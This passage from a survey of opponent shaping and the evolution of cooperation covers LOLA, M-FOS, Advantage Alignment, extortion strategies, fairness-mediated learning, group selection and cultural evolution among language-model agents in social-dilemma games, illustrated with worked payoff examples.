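The factor ∂V₁/∂v measures how much the learner gains if the partner's parameter rises. The last factor measures how much changing u alters the partner's gradient. If each player has several parameters, the shaping term is the sum of these products over all the partner's parameters. Strictly, step 4 produces one more term, because u also affects how much the learner gains from the partner's change. Foerster and colleagues left it out to focus on steering the partner.

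In the one-shot donation game, the shaping term is zero because the partner's gradient is −c whatever the learner does. A LOLA learner therefore defects, as a naive learner does. Shaping can work only in games where the learner's behaviour changes how much the partner gains or loses by cooperating.

Reactive strategies in the repeated game provide one. Suppose both players are at (0.1, 0.05), close to always-defect, with b = 3 and c = 1. Treating p and q themselves as the parameters, the two parts of the learner's update are:

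| Probability | Ordinary gradient | Shaping term | Total with η = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p (after cooperation) | −0.045 | +8.0η | +0.76 |
| q (after defection) | −0.81 | −5.8η | −1.38 |

A naive learner lowers both its probability of cooperating after its partner cooperates (p) and its probability of cooperating after its partner defects (q). The LOLA learner raises p and lowers q, which moves it towards tit-for-tat. Once its degree of reciprocity exceeds 1/3, its partner earns more by cooperating more, and so learns to do so.

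Shaping can also stop a reciprocator from giving up its influence over its partner. For example, a learner at (0.6, 0.05) may face a partner at (0.15, 0.5), which cooperates often but does not reciprocate. The ordinary gradient for the learner's p is −0.70, and the shaping term is about +2.7η, so the learner keeps raising p only if η exceeds about 0.25. If it expects smaller updates from its partner, it exploits the partner, as a naive learner would.

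### What LOLA achieved

Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Adding 2 to every payoff makes it a donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, in which mutual cooperation earns 1 per round and mutual defection 0. On this scale, over 50 training runs with exact gradients, pairs of naive learners averaged 0.02 and pairs of LOLA learners averaged 0.94, mostly by playing tit-for-tat. When the learners had to estimate their gradients from sampled games, the LOLA pairs still averaged 0.83.

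A separate comparison pitted the two learning rules against each other. These are the payoffs to the player named in the left-hand column:

| | Partner is naive | Partner uses LOLA |
|---|---|---|
| **Naive learner** | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| **LOLA learner** | 0.72 | 0.96 |

A player does better with LOLA whichever rule its partner uses. When a LOLA learner faces a naive learner, the LOLA learner earns 0.72 and the naive learner earns 0.46, both far more than naive learners earn against each other.

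LOLA worked less well when the learners had less information. In the Coin Game, two players, each with their own colour, move around a small grid picking up coins. A player gains 1 for each coin they pick up and loses 2 each time the other player picks up a coin of their colour. Naive learners picked up coins of either colour. LOLA learners that could read each other's parameters picked up their own colour about 80% of the time, compared with about 60% for those that had to infer the other player's policy from its moves.

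### Two shapers who each expect a pupil

LOLA's exact update rule requires the partner's parameters, payoffs and learning method. It accounts for only the partner's next update, and its second derivatives are hard to estimate from samples. It is also inconsistent when two LOLA learners interact, because each treats the other as a naive learner.

This inconsistency shows up in the game of chicken. Two drivers head for each other, and a driver who goes straight gains if the other swerves, but each loses 100 if neither does. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) found that LOLA learners tended to go straight to teach the other driver to swerve. This worked against most learners, but two LOLA learners playing each other averaged −86 each.

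*COLA* (Willi, Letcher and colleagues, 2022) examined whether better assumptions about the partner would help. A second-order LOLA learner assumes that its partner uses LOLA, a third-order learner assumes that its partner is second-order, and so on. In one simple game with an assumed step size of 0.1, the mismatch between what the learners expected of each other and what they did shrank almost to zero at higher orders. With a step size of 1, it grew from 128 for ordinary LOLA to more than 131,000 at the sixth order.

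COLA avoids the regress by training two neural networks to output a pair of updates, each correct given the other. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, its learners reached nearly the highest total payoff without learning tit-for-tat. LOLA can also push learners away from outcomes that ordinary gradient learning would keep stable. Researchers had attributed this problem to LOLA's inconsistency, but Willi and colleagues proved that consistency does not fix it.

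### Learning over many updates

Lu and colleagues' method, M-FOS, learns from experience with the partner and treats each whole game as a single move in a larger game. After every game, the partner updates by whatever method it uses, and M-FOS chooses its own policy for the next one. Its reward is the total over 100 games, so a poor result now can be worthwhile if the partner's later updates make up for it. M-FOS needs no second derivatives and no model of how the partner learns, although in the simplest games it takes the partner's current policy as input.

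With 2 again added to every payoff, the results in the repeated prisoner's dilemma were:

| Partner | M-FOS earns | Partner earns |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | 1.49 | −0.14 |
| LOLA learner | 1.27 | −0.09 |
| Another M-FOS learner | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The naive learner scored below 0, the payoff it could have guaranteed by always defecting. M-FOS first played tit-for-tat until the partner was cooperating, then alternated between defection and a policy that gave some reward for cooperating. It switched each time before the partner's gradient steps had adapted to the previous policy. When Lu and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to train M-FOS against LOLA, it learned to exploit LOLA, but when they used a standard policy gradient method, the two cooperated almost fully.

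The cooperation between M-FOS learners depended on the training schedule. Each learner began with naive partners, which Lu and colleagues gradually replaced with other M-FOS learners.

*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi et al., 2024) identified a problem for shapers that learn from samples. A naive learner usually plays many games in parallel and then makes one update. With 100 parallel games, a single move in one of them has about a hundredth of the influence on that update, but the update changes the learner's behaviour in all 100 games that follow. A shaper that credits the move only with what happens later in the same game misses 99% of the effect.

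Meulemans and colleagues' rule credits each move with the payoffs from the rest of its own game and the later payoffs from all the parallel games. It works without access to the partner's parameters or knowledge of its learning rule. The shaper is a recurrent network whose memory extends over many games, so it can detect how the partner is changing. Agents trained this way on a mixture of partners cooperated with each other. The same networks ended up defecting when trained with M-FOS's update, which gives too much weight to the current game.

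### Advantage Alignment

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, reduced shaping to a small change in the ordinary policy gradient. Policy gradient methods commonly weight each action by its advantage, meaning how much better the result is than the player's expected payoff in that situation. Let A₁ and A₂ be the learner's and the partner's advantages. In round t, the learner replaces its own advantage with:

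A₁(t) + βγ × [sum over earlier rounds k of γᵗ⁻ᵏ A₁(k)] × A₂(t)

The discount factor γ makes older rounds count for less, and β sets the strength of shaping. The derivation assumes that the partner favours actions with high expected payoffs. If the partner did something earlier that helped the learner, the learner wants that action to look valuable to the partner, so it now does something good for the partner. If the partner's earlier actions did harm, it does the opposite:

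| Learner's recent results | Action that helps the partner | Action that harms the partner |
|---|---|---|
| Better than expected | Becomes more likely | Becomes less likely |
| Worse than expected | Becomes less likely | Becomes more likely |

In the donation game, if we ignore effects on later rounds, the rule reinforces cooperation when βγS exceeds the familiar threshold c/b, where S is the sum in square brackets. For a learner that cooperates with probability x, cooperating has an average advantage of −c(1 − x) for itself and b(1 − x) for its partner, so the modified advantage is (1 − x)(βγSb − c). A good recent history takes the place of a reciprocal partner. In the first round there is no history, so S is zero and the learner defects more, as it would in the one-shot game.

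Duque and colleagues found that learners using this rule came close to tit-for-tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In the Coin Game, the learners cooperated with each other, and permanent defectors did not exploit them. They also proved that LOLA's shaping term can be written as a product of the two players' advantages, under a technical condition on the partner's parameters, and that the extra term vanishes at any Nash equilibrium, so two learners that already always defect get no push away from defection.

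The method still needs an estimate of the partner's payoffs, but it takes far less computation than LOLA. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) uses it to train language models for that reason. With more than two players, the learner adds up the other players' advantages. Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, applied this version to a simulation of companies and investors facing climate risk, where it produced more total wealth than ordinary policy gradient learning. They first had to make spending on climate protection 70 times as effective, because the original simulation was not a social dilemma.

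### Extortion

Several of these methods learned to extort naive partners. In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered zero-determinant strategies, which let one player fix a linear relation between the two players' payoffs whatever the other does. If a player uses an extortionate one, their gain over mutual defection is a fixed multiple of their partner's.

In the donation game, a reactive strategy is enough. Suppose a player never cooperates after a defection (q = 0) and cooperates with probability p after the partner has cooperated. In the long run it cooperates p times as often as the partner. If the partner cooperates in a share x of the rounds, the extortioner earns (b − cp)x and the partner earns (bp − c)x. With b = 3 and c = 1, a partner that always cooperates produces these payoffs:

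| Extortioner's p | Extortioner earns | Partner earns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (tit-for-tat) | 2 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 2.6 | 0.2 |

As long as p is above c/b, the partner earns more the more it cooperates, so always cooperating is its best reply. A naive learner that follows its own gradient therefore ends up with an unequal outcome. According to *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012), Press and Dyson concluded that such strategies would dominate any partner that adapts to raise its payoff, including one that adapts by Darwinian evolution.

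The conclusion fails within a single population because extortioners also meet each other. If each cooperates only 0.7 times as often as the other, cooperation dies out and both earn 0. Suppose extortioners with p = 0.7 enter a population of unconditional cooperators. The first extortioner earns 2.3 while the cooperators earn 2, so extortion spreads. But a cooperator earns 1.1 against an extortioner, while an extortioner earns nothing against another extortioner. The extortioners' advantage therefore disappears when they make up 21% of the population. Defectors can then invade, since they earn 3 against every unconditional cooperator.

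*The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) also concludes that extortion cannot be the outcome of evolution, but adds that it can help cooperation to start. The donation game suggests why. An extortioner among defectors earns 0, the same as they do, so extortioners can accumulate by chance. Once they make up more than 48% of the population, even an unconditional cooperator earns more than the defectors, because extortioners return most of its help.

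Generous strategies do better in the long run. A generous player accepts the larger share of the losses when cooperation is incomplete, whereas an extortioner takes the larger share of the gains from cooperation. Two generous players cooperate fully. *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) found that generous zero-determinant strategies resist replacement by other strategies in all but the smallest populations. In very small populations, an individual can get ahead by lowering its few rivals' payoffs, and in a population of two, an extortioner only has to outscore one other player.

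Extortion also does much better when the two players belong to separate populations, such as a host species and the microbes living inside it. Hosts then extort microbes and never play against other hosts. Similarly, a shaper trained only with naive partners never meets another shaper. Extortioners could also do well within one population if they recognised each other and extorted only the other players.

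### When two extortioners learn

Two extortioners earn nothing from each other if their strategies are fixed, but they may end up cooperating if they learn. If both start at (0.7, 0) and follow their ordinary gradients, each faces a partner whose degree of reciprocity, 0.7, is well above c/b, so both become more cooperative, raising first q and then p. The quantity (1 − p)² + q² stays constant, so they move along an arc around tit-for-tat to (1, 0.3), where both are generous and each earns 2 per round.

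The extortion must not be too harsh. If both players start with p below about 0.53, their degree of reciprocity falls to c/b before they reach full cooperation. The gradients then vanish, and the players stop at partial cooperation. For example, two players who start at (0.4, 0) end up cooperating in only about 11% of rounds.

Meulemans and colleagues found the same transition among learning-aware agents, using exact gradients and memory-one strategies in a donation game with b = 2 and c = 1:

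- Agents trained with naive learners learned to extort them, even if they started from always-defect.
- When two of these extortioners then trained with each other, both became cooperative.
- Agents trained with a mixture of naive and learning-aware partners learned to cooperate, but agents trained only with other learning-aware agents did not escape mutual defection.

Naive learners matter in the mixture because they visibly respond to how others treat them, which gives shapers a reason to stop defecting. Each shaper also faces other shapers, which resist extortion and so push it towards cooperation. In a group made up only of shapers, no agent learns quickly enough for the others to see the effect of their behaviour.

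The same reasoning explains why LOLA learners cooperate. A LOLA learner calculates its update against a simulated naive partner that starts from the real partner's policy. After only a few simulated updates, that partner still behaves much like the real one, which is itself a shaper. When Meulemans and colleagues extended the look-ahead to 20 updates, the simulated partner became easy to shape, both LOLA learners tried to extort each other, and their payoffs fell. Adding the ordinary gradient back into the update improved the result.

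### Shaping a partner that learns within the game

These experiments divide players into naive learners, which update often, and shapers, which update rarely. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) removes this division. Its agents are recurrent networks with access to everything that has happened in the current 100-round game. They can learn in context, which means they infer what kind of partner they have and adapt during the game without any change to their parameters. Other agents can then shape this fast adaptation.

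Weis and colleagues had each agent play half its training games with another learning agent and half with fixed partners that used randomly drawn memory-one strategies. The agents weren't told which kind of partner they had. They learned to cooperate with each other both under a standard policy gradient method and under a new method in which the network predicts how the game will continue and favours actions with better predicted payoffs.

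Weis and colleagues then examined the steps of this process separately. Agents trained only with the random fixed partners learned to find a good response to each one within a single game. When the researchers froze one of these agents and trained a new agent against it, the new agent learned to extort the frozen one. Two of these extorting agents, trained together, pushed each other towards cooperation, both within games and from one training update to the next.

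Two changes to the training led to mutual defection instead of cooperation. In one, the agents played only with another learning agent, so they had little reason to learn to adapt. In the other, Weis and colleagues told the agents at the start who the partner was. An agent that already knows its partner does not need to infer anything from the partner's behaviour, so the partner has less influence over it. Cooperation therefore depended on the agents being uncertain enough to be open to extortion.

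The last step was less reliable with the standard method. Pairs of extortioners at first moved towards cooperation, but some later returned to defection, depending on the random starting conditions. Full training with the mixed partners led to cooperation under both methods.

### A language model as shaper

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) tested whether language models can shape each other through play alone. The experiments used Gemma-2-2b, a small open model, which chose each move by producing a single word or letter. Two copies trained as naive learners in the repeated prisoner's dilemma ended up defecting against each other.

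The ShapeLLM method turns one copy into a shaper by changing what it observes and when it learns. The two copies play five consecutive games of 20 rounds each. The naive copy observes only the previous round and updates after every game. The shaper also observes a running count of how often each combination of moves has occurred, and it updates only after all five games, to raise its total payoff across them. It therefore plays through several of the partner's updates before making one of its own.

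The shapers steered their partners into exploitable behaviour in the prisoner's dilemma, matching pennies and chicken. In games where the players' interests were closer, including a cooperative version of the prisoner's dilemma, shaping raised the joint payoff. The result extends shaping to language models, but the models chose between only two labelled moves, and the counts in the prompt gave the shaper a summary of how its partner was changing.

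### A learned rule for learning

*Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a network, called DUOS, to serve as an agent's learning rule. After each match, DUOS takes the agent's own experience and payoff table as input and outputs how much to change the agent's probability of cooperating in each situation. Training adjusts the network to raise the agent's payoff over 100 matches. After training, DUOS has no access to the partner's policy, payoffs or learning rule.

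In a prisoner's dilemma with a payoff of 3 for mutual cooperation, DUOS and a naive learner each cooperated about half the time at first. After 50 matches, the naive learner cooperated in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in 16.4%. When Lee and colleagues replayed the matches with DUOS fixed at its final policy from the start, the naive learner cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds. The naive learner had cooperated because of the sequence of policies DUOS used, so the exploitation came from shaping rather than from a fixed strategy of the kind Press and Dyson described.

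Two agents using DUOS reached mutual cooperation in 99.8% of the final rounds, even when their rules came from separate training runs. This is weaker evidence that selfish shapers come to cooperate, because in self-play training Lee and colleagues credited both sides with the mean of their payoffs, which favours cooperation even in a one-shot donation game. With naive learners, they credited DUOS only with its own payoff.

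DUOS had the best average score across the five games in Lee and colleagues' tournament. It ranked first in the prisoner's dilemma because the ranking counted total payoff, although it earned less than its partner in six of its eight pairings. In the Coin Game, its rule became an ordinary policy gradient, so it did no shaping. Lee and colleagues left Advantage Alignment out of the comparison because they could not reproduce its published results well enough.

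### Does selection shape?

A mutant can also change how others evolve. For example, if reciprocators become common enough, selection favours cooperation in everyone who meets them. But the selection gradient holds the residents' traits fixed, so it has no equivalent of LOLA's shaping term.

Suppose a behaviour lowers an individual's payoff by 0.1 but eventually causes the whole population to cooperate more, which raises every member's payoff by 1. A learner gains 0.9 from the behaviour, so a shaping rule reinforces it. A mutant also gains 0.9, but everyone else gains 1. The mutant's share of the population falls because, under the replicator equation, a type's growth depends on its payoff relative to the average. A shaper does not compete with its partner for population share, so it can gain from a change that helps its partner even more.

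The difference is larger still because a partner's population takes generations to respond, and by then the mutant is dead. Selection can favour the mutant's behaviour only if enough of the benefit goes to its descendants or other relatives, for instance because they stay with the partners it has changed. A host that extorts cooperation from its microbes, for example, spreads that trait only if the more cooperative microbes end up with its own offspring rather than equally with all hosts. Relatedness is therefore part of the explanation again, although a lone shaper does not need it.

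An animal that lives long enough to change how another animal learns can itself benefit from that change. This resembles opponent shaping more closely, but the partner changes through learning, and selection acts only on the first animal's ability to influence the partner.

### Shaping as exploitation

The shaping term favours any change in the partner that raises the shaper's payoff, whether or not it makes the partner more cooperative. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) makes this explicit for a method that acts on other players' beliefs. In that method, the reward function determines whether the shaper moves those beliefs towards cooperation, concealment or confusion.

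A naive learner can gain from being shaped. Facing an extortioner with p = 0.7, it earns 1.1, whereas two naive learners would probably earn nothing. Meulemans and colleagues found a similar result in a game where players harvest apples that grow only if someone cleans a river. Their shapers left most of the cleaning to the naive learners, but these learners still earned more than they did with agents trained by other methods. M-FOS, however, held its naive partner below the payoff of mutual defection, so a shaper's interest in keeping its partner responsive does not guarantee that the partner gains.

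Training an agent to exploit naive learners does not prepare it to cooperate with agents like itself. In Lee and colleagues' tournament, the version of M-FOS trained only with naive learners scored close to the bottom when it played the prisoner's dilemma against copies of itself. The version whose training gradually shifted from naive learners to partners like itself cooperated almost fully.

A partner could protect itself by refusing to adapt, but it would lose the gains from cooperation. Another defence is to train against exploiters. Lee and colleagues repeatedly trained opponents to exploit DUOS and added them to its training partners. In matching pennies, where one player's gain is the other's loss, this reduced the amount an exploiter could win against DUOS from 0.376 to 0.144 per round.

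## Selection acting on learning rules, objectives and groups

Agents that learn during their lives may also inherit traits that affect how they learn, such as a goal or the amount of noise in their choices. Selection then favors agents whose learning leads to higher payoffs. A learning rule that causes losses at first can spread if it eventually leads to higher payoffs, whereas a naive learner rejects any change that lowers its immediate payoff.

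### A learner that values fairness

McAvoy and colleagues, who found that only about 6% of selfish pairs learned to cooperate, also designed a rule that does better. They call it fairness-mediated team learning (FMTL). An FMTL learner tries small random changes to its memory-one strategy, as their selfish learners do, but it judges the changes differently. At each step it has one of two goals:

- Efficiency: it accepts a change that raises the sum of the two players' payoffs.
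- Fairness: it accepts a change that narrows the gap between them.

The learner chooses efficiency with probability e^(−d²/2σ²), where d is the current gap between the payoffs and σ is the learner's tolerance for inequality. With σ = 0.1, the value for the donation game, it always chooses efficiency when the payoffs are equal. At a gap of 0.1 it does so 61% of the time, and at a gap of 0.3 only 1% of the time.

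One FMTL learner can lead a selfish partner out of mutual defection. With b = 2 and c = 1, this happens in four steps:

1. Both players earn 0, so the FMTL learner tries to raise the total. Cooperating costs it 1 and gives its partner 2, so it accepts changes that make it cooperate occasionally.
2. The partner is now ahead, and the FMTL learner mostly accepts changes that narrow the gap. These keep its cooperation rare while the partner still defects.
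3. Each change also shifts the learner's responses to cooperation, which a permanent defector never triggers. These responses drift until they happen to reward cooperation enough to make it worthwhile.
4. The selfish partner starts to cooperate because doing so now raises its own payoff. The gap closes, and the FMTL learner returns to raising the total.

Two selfish learners that always defect never reach the third step. No change can raise a player's payoff against a permanent defector, so both players reject every change and their responses to cooperation stay at zero.

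A learner that values only efficiency ends up cooperating unconditionally, and its selfish partner exploits it, while a learner that values only fairness reaches equal but low payoffs. Adding fairness to efficiency limits the losses from exploitation, because cooperating with a permanent defector in a share x of the rounds opens a payoff gap of 3x. At 10% cooperation the gap is 0.3, and the learner cooperates less. However, a learner that values both goals has to know how a change affects its partner's payoff, which a selfish learner can ignore.

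The table gives the share of pairs that came close to the highest total payoff the game allows:

| Game | Two selfish learners | FMTL and selfish |
|---|---|---|
| Donation game | 6% | Over 99% |
| Prisoner's dilemma where taking turns pays best | 5% | Over 99% |
| Prisoner's dilemma where a lone cooperator lowers the total | 3% | 20% |
| Stag hunt where a lone cooperator raises the total | 63% | 90% |
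| Stag hunt where a lone cooperator lowers the total | 38% | 60% |

In a stag hunt, a player's best reply is to match the other player's choice to cooperate or defect. In the last game in the table, two cooperators earn 4 each and two defectors earn 2 each. If one of two defectors switches to cooperation, it gets 0 and the other gets 3, so their total falls from 4 to 3. An FMTL learner therefore has no incentive to switch, and even two of them can remain stuck in mutual defection.

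### Selection needs to wait for learning

McAvoy and colleagues then let selection act on the learning rules themselves. Members of a large population form random pairs and adapt to their partners for a set number of learning steps. Each rule's share of the population then changes under the replicator equation, according to the payoffs its users have reached. Individuals inherit or copy a learning rule and use it to find their own strategies.

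The outcome in the donation game with b = 2 and c = 1 depends on how long learning lasts:

| Learning steps before selection | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Fewer than about 20 | Selfish learning takes over |
| About 20 to 60 | Either rule can win, depending on their starting shares |
| More than about 60 | FMTL takes over, even from a share of 1 in 1,000 |

In the first few steps, an FMTL learner gives help and receives little in return, so selection that acts this early favors its selfish partner. After enough steps, both members of a mixed pair earn nearly 1 per round, while most selfish pairs still earn close to 0, so a rare FMTL learner does far better than the typical selfish learner.

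In every game that McAvoy and colleagues studied, a selfish learner earned at least as much as its FMTL partner, yet selfish learning could still die out. Selection depends on each rule's average payoff across the population, and selfish learners lower their own average when they meet each other. An FMTL learner changes only its own partner's behavior, while the many selfish pairs elsewhere continue to defect. In the earlier case, by contrast, a mutant made the whole population more cooperative and so helped its rivals more than itself.

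FMTL also displaces selfish learning in the stag hunt if learning lasts long enough, although it does not always reach the efficient outcome. It fails to displace selfish learning only in games where selfish learners already earn the highest possible average payoff but divide it unequally. The replicator equation does not account for inequality, so fairness brings no advantage in those games.

The model has only two learning rules, which may make FMTL look more stable than it is. A learner that valued only efficiency would probably do as well as the others in a population of FMTL learners. Such learners could accumulate by chance, and selfish learners could then exploit them, just as defectors exploit the unconditional cooperators that accumulate after tit-for-tat has spread. McAvoy and colleagues also tuned σ for each game, though they report similar results with σ = 0.25 throughout.

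### Evidence from people

McAvoy and colleagues looked for signs of selfish learning in an earlier experiment. Students had played 60 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against a computer, without knowing what their opponent was. The computer used either an extortionate or a generous strategy. In the strongest versions of both, when a student's cooperation earned the computer an extra cent, the student earned an extra third of a cent. A selfish learner should therefore learn to cooperate equally well with both.

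Students cooperated in 31.3% of the first three rounds, whichever computer they played. By the last three rounds, the rate had risen to 85.4% against the generous computer but only to 33.3% against the extortionate one. With milder versions of the strategies, the difference was smaller and not statistically significant, and it disappeared when participants knew they were playing a computer.

The results count against purely selfish learning, at least when people think their opponent is human. They are weaker evidence for FMTL in particular, because any strong dislike of unequal payoffs would produce the same pattern. Only 28 students faced the two strongest strategies.

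### How much noise selection favours

Learners may also inherit how closely they follow payoffs. In Couto, Santos and Hilbe (2026), in *Evolution of noisy learning in games*, a player occasionally compares its action with the alternative and switches with probability:

1/(1 + e^(−β × gain))

The gain is the extra payoff from switching, and β is the player's sensitivity to payoffs. At β = 0 the player switches half the time regardless of the gain, while at high β it nearly always takes the better action. Players keep the same β while they learn, and selection then acts on their average payoffs.

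In the one-shot donation game, cooperating always earns c less than defecting, so a player with payoff sensitivity β ends up cooperating with probability 1/(1 + e^(βc)), the same as a softmax Q-learner at temperature 1/β. The partner's cooperation does not depend on the player's β, so a player with a higher β donates less often but receives just as much. Selection therefore keeps raising β, and the cooperation that exploration produces in this game would not survive selection on exploration. With c = 1, cooperation falls from 50% at β = 0 to 12% at β = 2 and 0.7% at β = 5.

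Couto and colleagues found the same continual rise in most prisoner's dilemmas, but not in every game. In snowdrift, which has the same structure as hawk and dove, each player does best by choosing the opposite of its partner's action. In their example, a defector who meets a cooperator earns 1.5, and the cooperator earns 0.1. Two cooperators earn 1 each, and two defectors earn 0.

A noisy player can gain from its own mistakes here. When it is the one earning 0.1, it loses little by switching to defection, and at β = 2 it switches 45% of the time it considers doing so. A more sensitive partner then tends to start cooperating, which raises the noisy player's payoff to 1.5. The noisy player is less likely to switch again, because that would lower its payoff by 0.5. In simulations, β settled at about 5.6 instead of rising further. In one stag hunt, the population split into a group that chose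 almost at random and a group that nearly always chose the best reply.

Accurate learning removes cooperation from the one-shot donation game but can support it when the game is repeated. Over ten rounds with b = 3 and c = 1, the choice between tit-for-tat and always-defect is a stag hunt, because each strategy is the better reply to itself. Against a partner equally likely to use either, tit-for-tat earns 9.5 on average and always-defect earns 1.5. Couto and colleagues found that in stag hunts where cooperation is the better choice against such a partner, sensitivity keeps rising and makes mutual cooperation more common.

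### Selection between groups

Selection can also favour cooperation if groups of cooperators contribute more offspring to the next generation than groups of defectors. Suppose two large groups have the same number of members, who play the donation game at random within their group. With b = 3 and c = 1, the payoffs are:

| | Cooperators | Defectors |
|---|---|---|
| Group with 80% cooperators | 1.4 | 2.4 |
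| Group with 20% cooperators | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| Average across both groups | 1.04 | 0.96 |

Defectors earn 1 more than cooperators within each group, but cooperators earn slightly more overall because most of them belong to the more successful group.

The Price equation gives the general condition. Let V be the total variance in cooperation and F the fraction of it that comes from differences between groups. A group's average payoff rises by b − c for each unit of average cooperation, so selection between groups contributes (b − c)FV. Within a group, cooperators pay c and receive no more than anyone else, which contributes −c(1 − F)V. The sum is (bF − c)V, so cooperation spreads if:

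bF > c

This is Hamilton's rule with F in place of relatedness. In the example F is 0.36, just above the threshold of 1/3.

More successful groups must also produce more offspring or more new groups. If every group contributed equally to the next generation, only selection within groups would remain, and defectors would take over. Something must also keep the groups different, because defectors become more common within each group and migration mixes the groups. Founding new groups with only a few individuals can restore the differences.

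Dividing naive learners into groups does not have this effect, because each learner's gradient is still −c. Training can use group selection only by copying successful agents or groups, or something that changes what the learners value.

### Evolving the reward

Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018) tried the last of these in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*. They trained 50 agents and drew groups of five to play two games. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some players leave the orchard to clean a river. In Harvest, apples stop growing back if players pick them too quickly. Each agent learned by policy gradient from its own apples plus an internal reward, which a small neural network calculated from all the players' recent rewards.

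Learning changed the agents' policies during their lives, and selection changed the reward networks more slowly. Agents that collected more reward had their policy weights and learning settings copied to others, with small mutations in the settings. Copying the weights also passed on what an agent had learned, unlike genetic inheritance in animals.

Wang and colleagues compared several ways of assigning reward networks and forming groups:

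| Reward network | Players in a group | Group's total reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | Random | About 0 in Cleanup and 400 in Harvest |
| None | Similarly cooperative | No better |
| One per agent, selected on that agent's reward | Random | No better in Cleanup, moderately better in Harvest |
| One per agent, selected on that agent's reward | Similarly cooperative | High in both games |
| One for the whole group, selected on the group's reward | Random | High in both games |

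When each agent had its own reward network and groups were random, a network that made its agent clean the river also helped agents with other networks, so selection favoured reward networks that encouraged selfish behaviour. Grouping cooperative agents together directed more of the benefit to networks that encouraged cooperation.

Grouping similar agents was not enough for cooperation without reward networks, even though selection still copied policies. This is plausibly because each copy kept learning from the reward for its own apples, and so learned to stop cleaning. An inherited reward network changes what the agent learns to do, so further learning no longer removes the cooperation that selection favoured.

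All five players in a game used the same reward network, which removed the need to identify cooperators, but they had different policies. Selection acted on each policy according to its own agent's reward, and on each reward network according to the total reward of all five players. The networks could therefore spread by making groups successful.

This group-level selection came from the designers' choice of the group's total as the measure of success, not from competition between agents. Lee and colleagues made a similar choice when they trained their update rule DUOS against itself. Wang and colleagues also gave every agent perfect knowledge of the others' rewards. Evolution had an advantage over simply adding up everyone's rewards because it could find a different reward for each game. In Cleanup, the evolved network mostly made agents value other players' rewards for their own sake, while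 in Harvest it needed a more complex rule.

### Strategies that language models pass on

Agents built from language models can inherit strategies as text, without any change to the models' weights. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, studied this in a donor game. A donor gives up some of its resources, and the recipient receives twice that amount. Players never meet the same partner twice, but the donor sees what the recipient gave in the previous round and up to two earlier donations in the same chain.

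Each generation had 12 agents, all using the same model. After 12 rounds, the six richest survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores, then wrote their own modified strategies. This provided inheritance and variation, although a new agent could combine ideas from all six survivors instead of copying one parent.

Over ten generations, average resources rose among agents using Claude 3.5 Sonnet but not reliably among those using Gemini 1.5 Flash or GPT-4o. Even with Claude, cooperation grew in only three of five runs. Agents in those three runs donated at least 50% on average in the first generation, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that cooperation grows only if it starts above some threshold, though five runs are too few to establish one.

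Selection may not have caused all of the improvement. In the best run with Claude, surviving agents were more generous than the others in six of the generations, as expected if the population rewarded generous donors. But new Claude agents were also often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. The models' tendencies when rewriting a strategy could therefore raise or lower cooperation without any selection.

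*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) shows how to separate the two effects. Its 20 agents all used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and solved arithmetic problems, so the study did not test cooperation. When an agent went bankrupt, Claude wrote instructions for its replacement by varying those of a successful survivor. The agents did not know the payment rule and received no feedback.

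In a market that fined wrong answers, accuracy rose from 37% to 94% over 25 rounds. In a control where survival and copying were random, it rose from 38% to 67%. The rise in the control was not statistically significant, but it was about half as large as the rise under selection, so rewriting alone may have improved accuracy. In a third market, which charged for each token (a word or part of a word) in an answer, accuracy fell to 10%. The charge favored shorter calculations, which contained more mistakes. A population could similarly lose cooperation through selection on a trait linked to it.

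### From pairs of agents to large groups

Experiments with newer models give different results for pairs and for large groups. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, asked GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash to write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Twelve agents then competed in a Moran process, in which successful agents are more likely to reproduce and each offspring replaces another agent. Offspring inherited their parent's attitude, and for each match an agent used a randomly chosen strategy that the model had written for that attitude.

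When the three attitudes started with equal numbers, the cooperative one won most often in ten of the twelve combinations of model and prompt, and the neutral one narrowly led in the other two. Cooperators did best with GPT-5.4 Mini, taking over in 70% of runs under one prompt. Its cooperative strategies were also well protected against aggressors. With the basic prompt, cooperators earned 3 per round from each other, and when they met aggressors, both sides earned about 1.07.

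Mistakes weakened this advantage. When each move had a 10% chance of changing to its opposite and eight of the twelve agents started out aggressive, aggression won in 52–77% of runs, depending on the model and prompt. Without selection, it would have won in 67%. Selection therefore had little consistent effect in either direction when agents made mistakes.

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulated 512 users who each chose one of three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini) and either a Collective or a Selfish attitude. Users tended to copy the model and attitude of users with higher payoffs, then received a new strategy written by that model. They played in random groups of four or 64, and strategies could depend on how many players had cooperated in earlier rounds but not on which ones.

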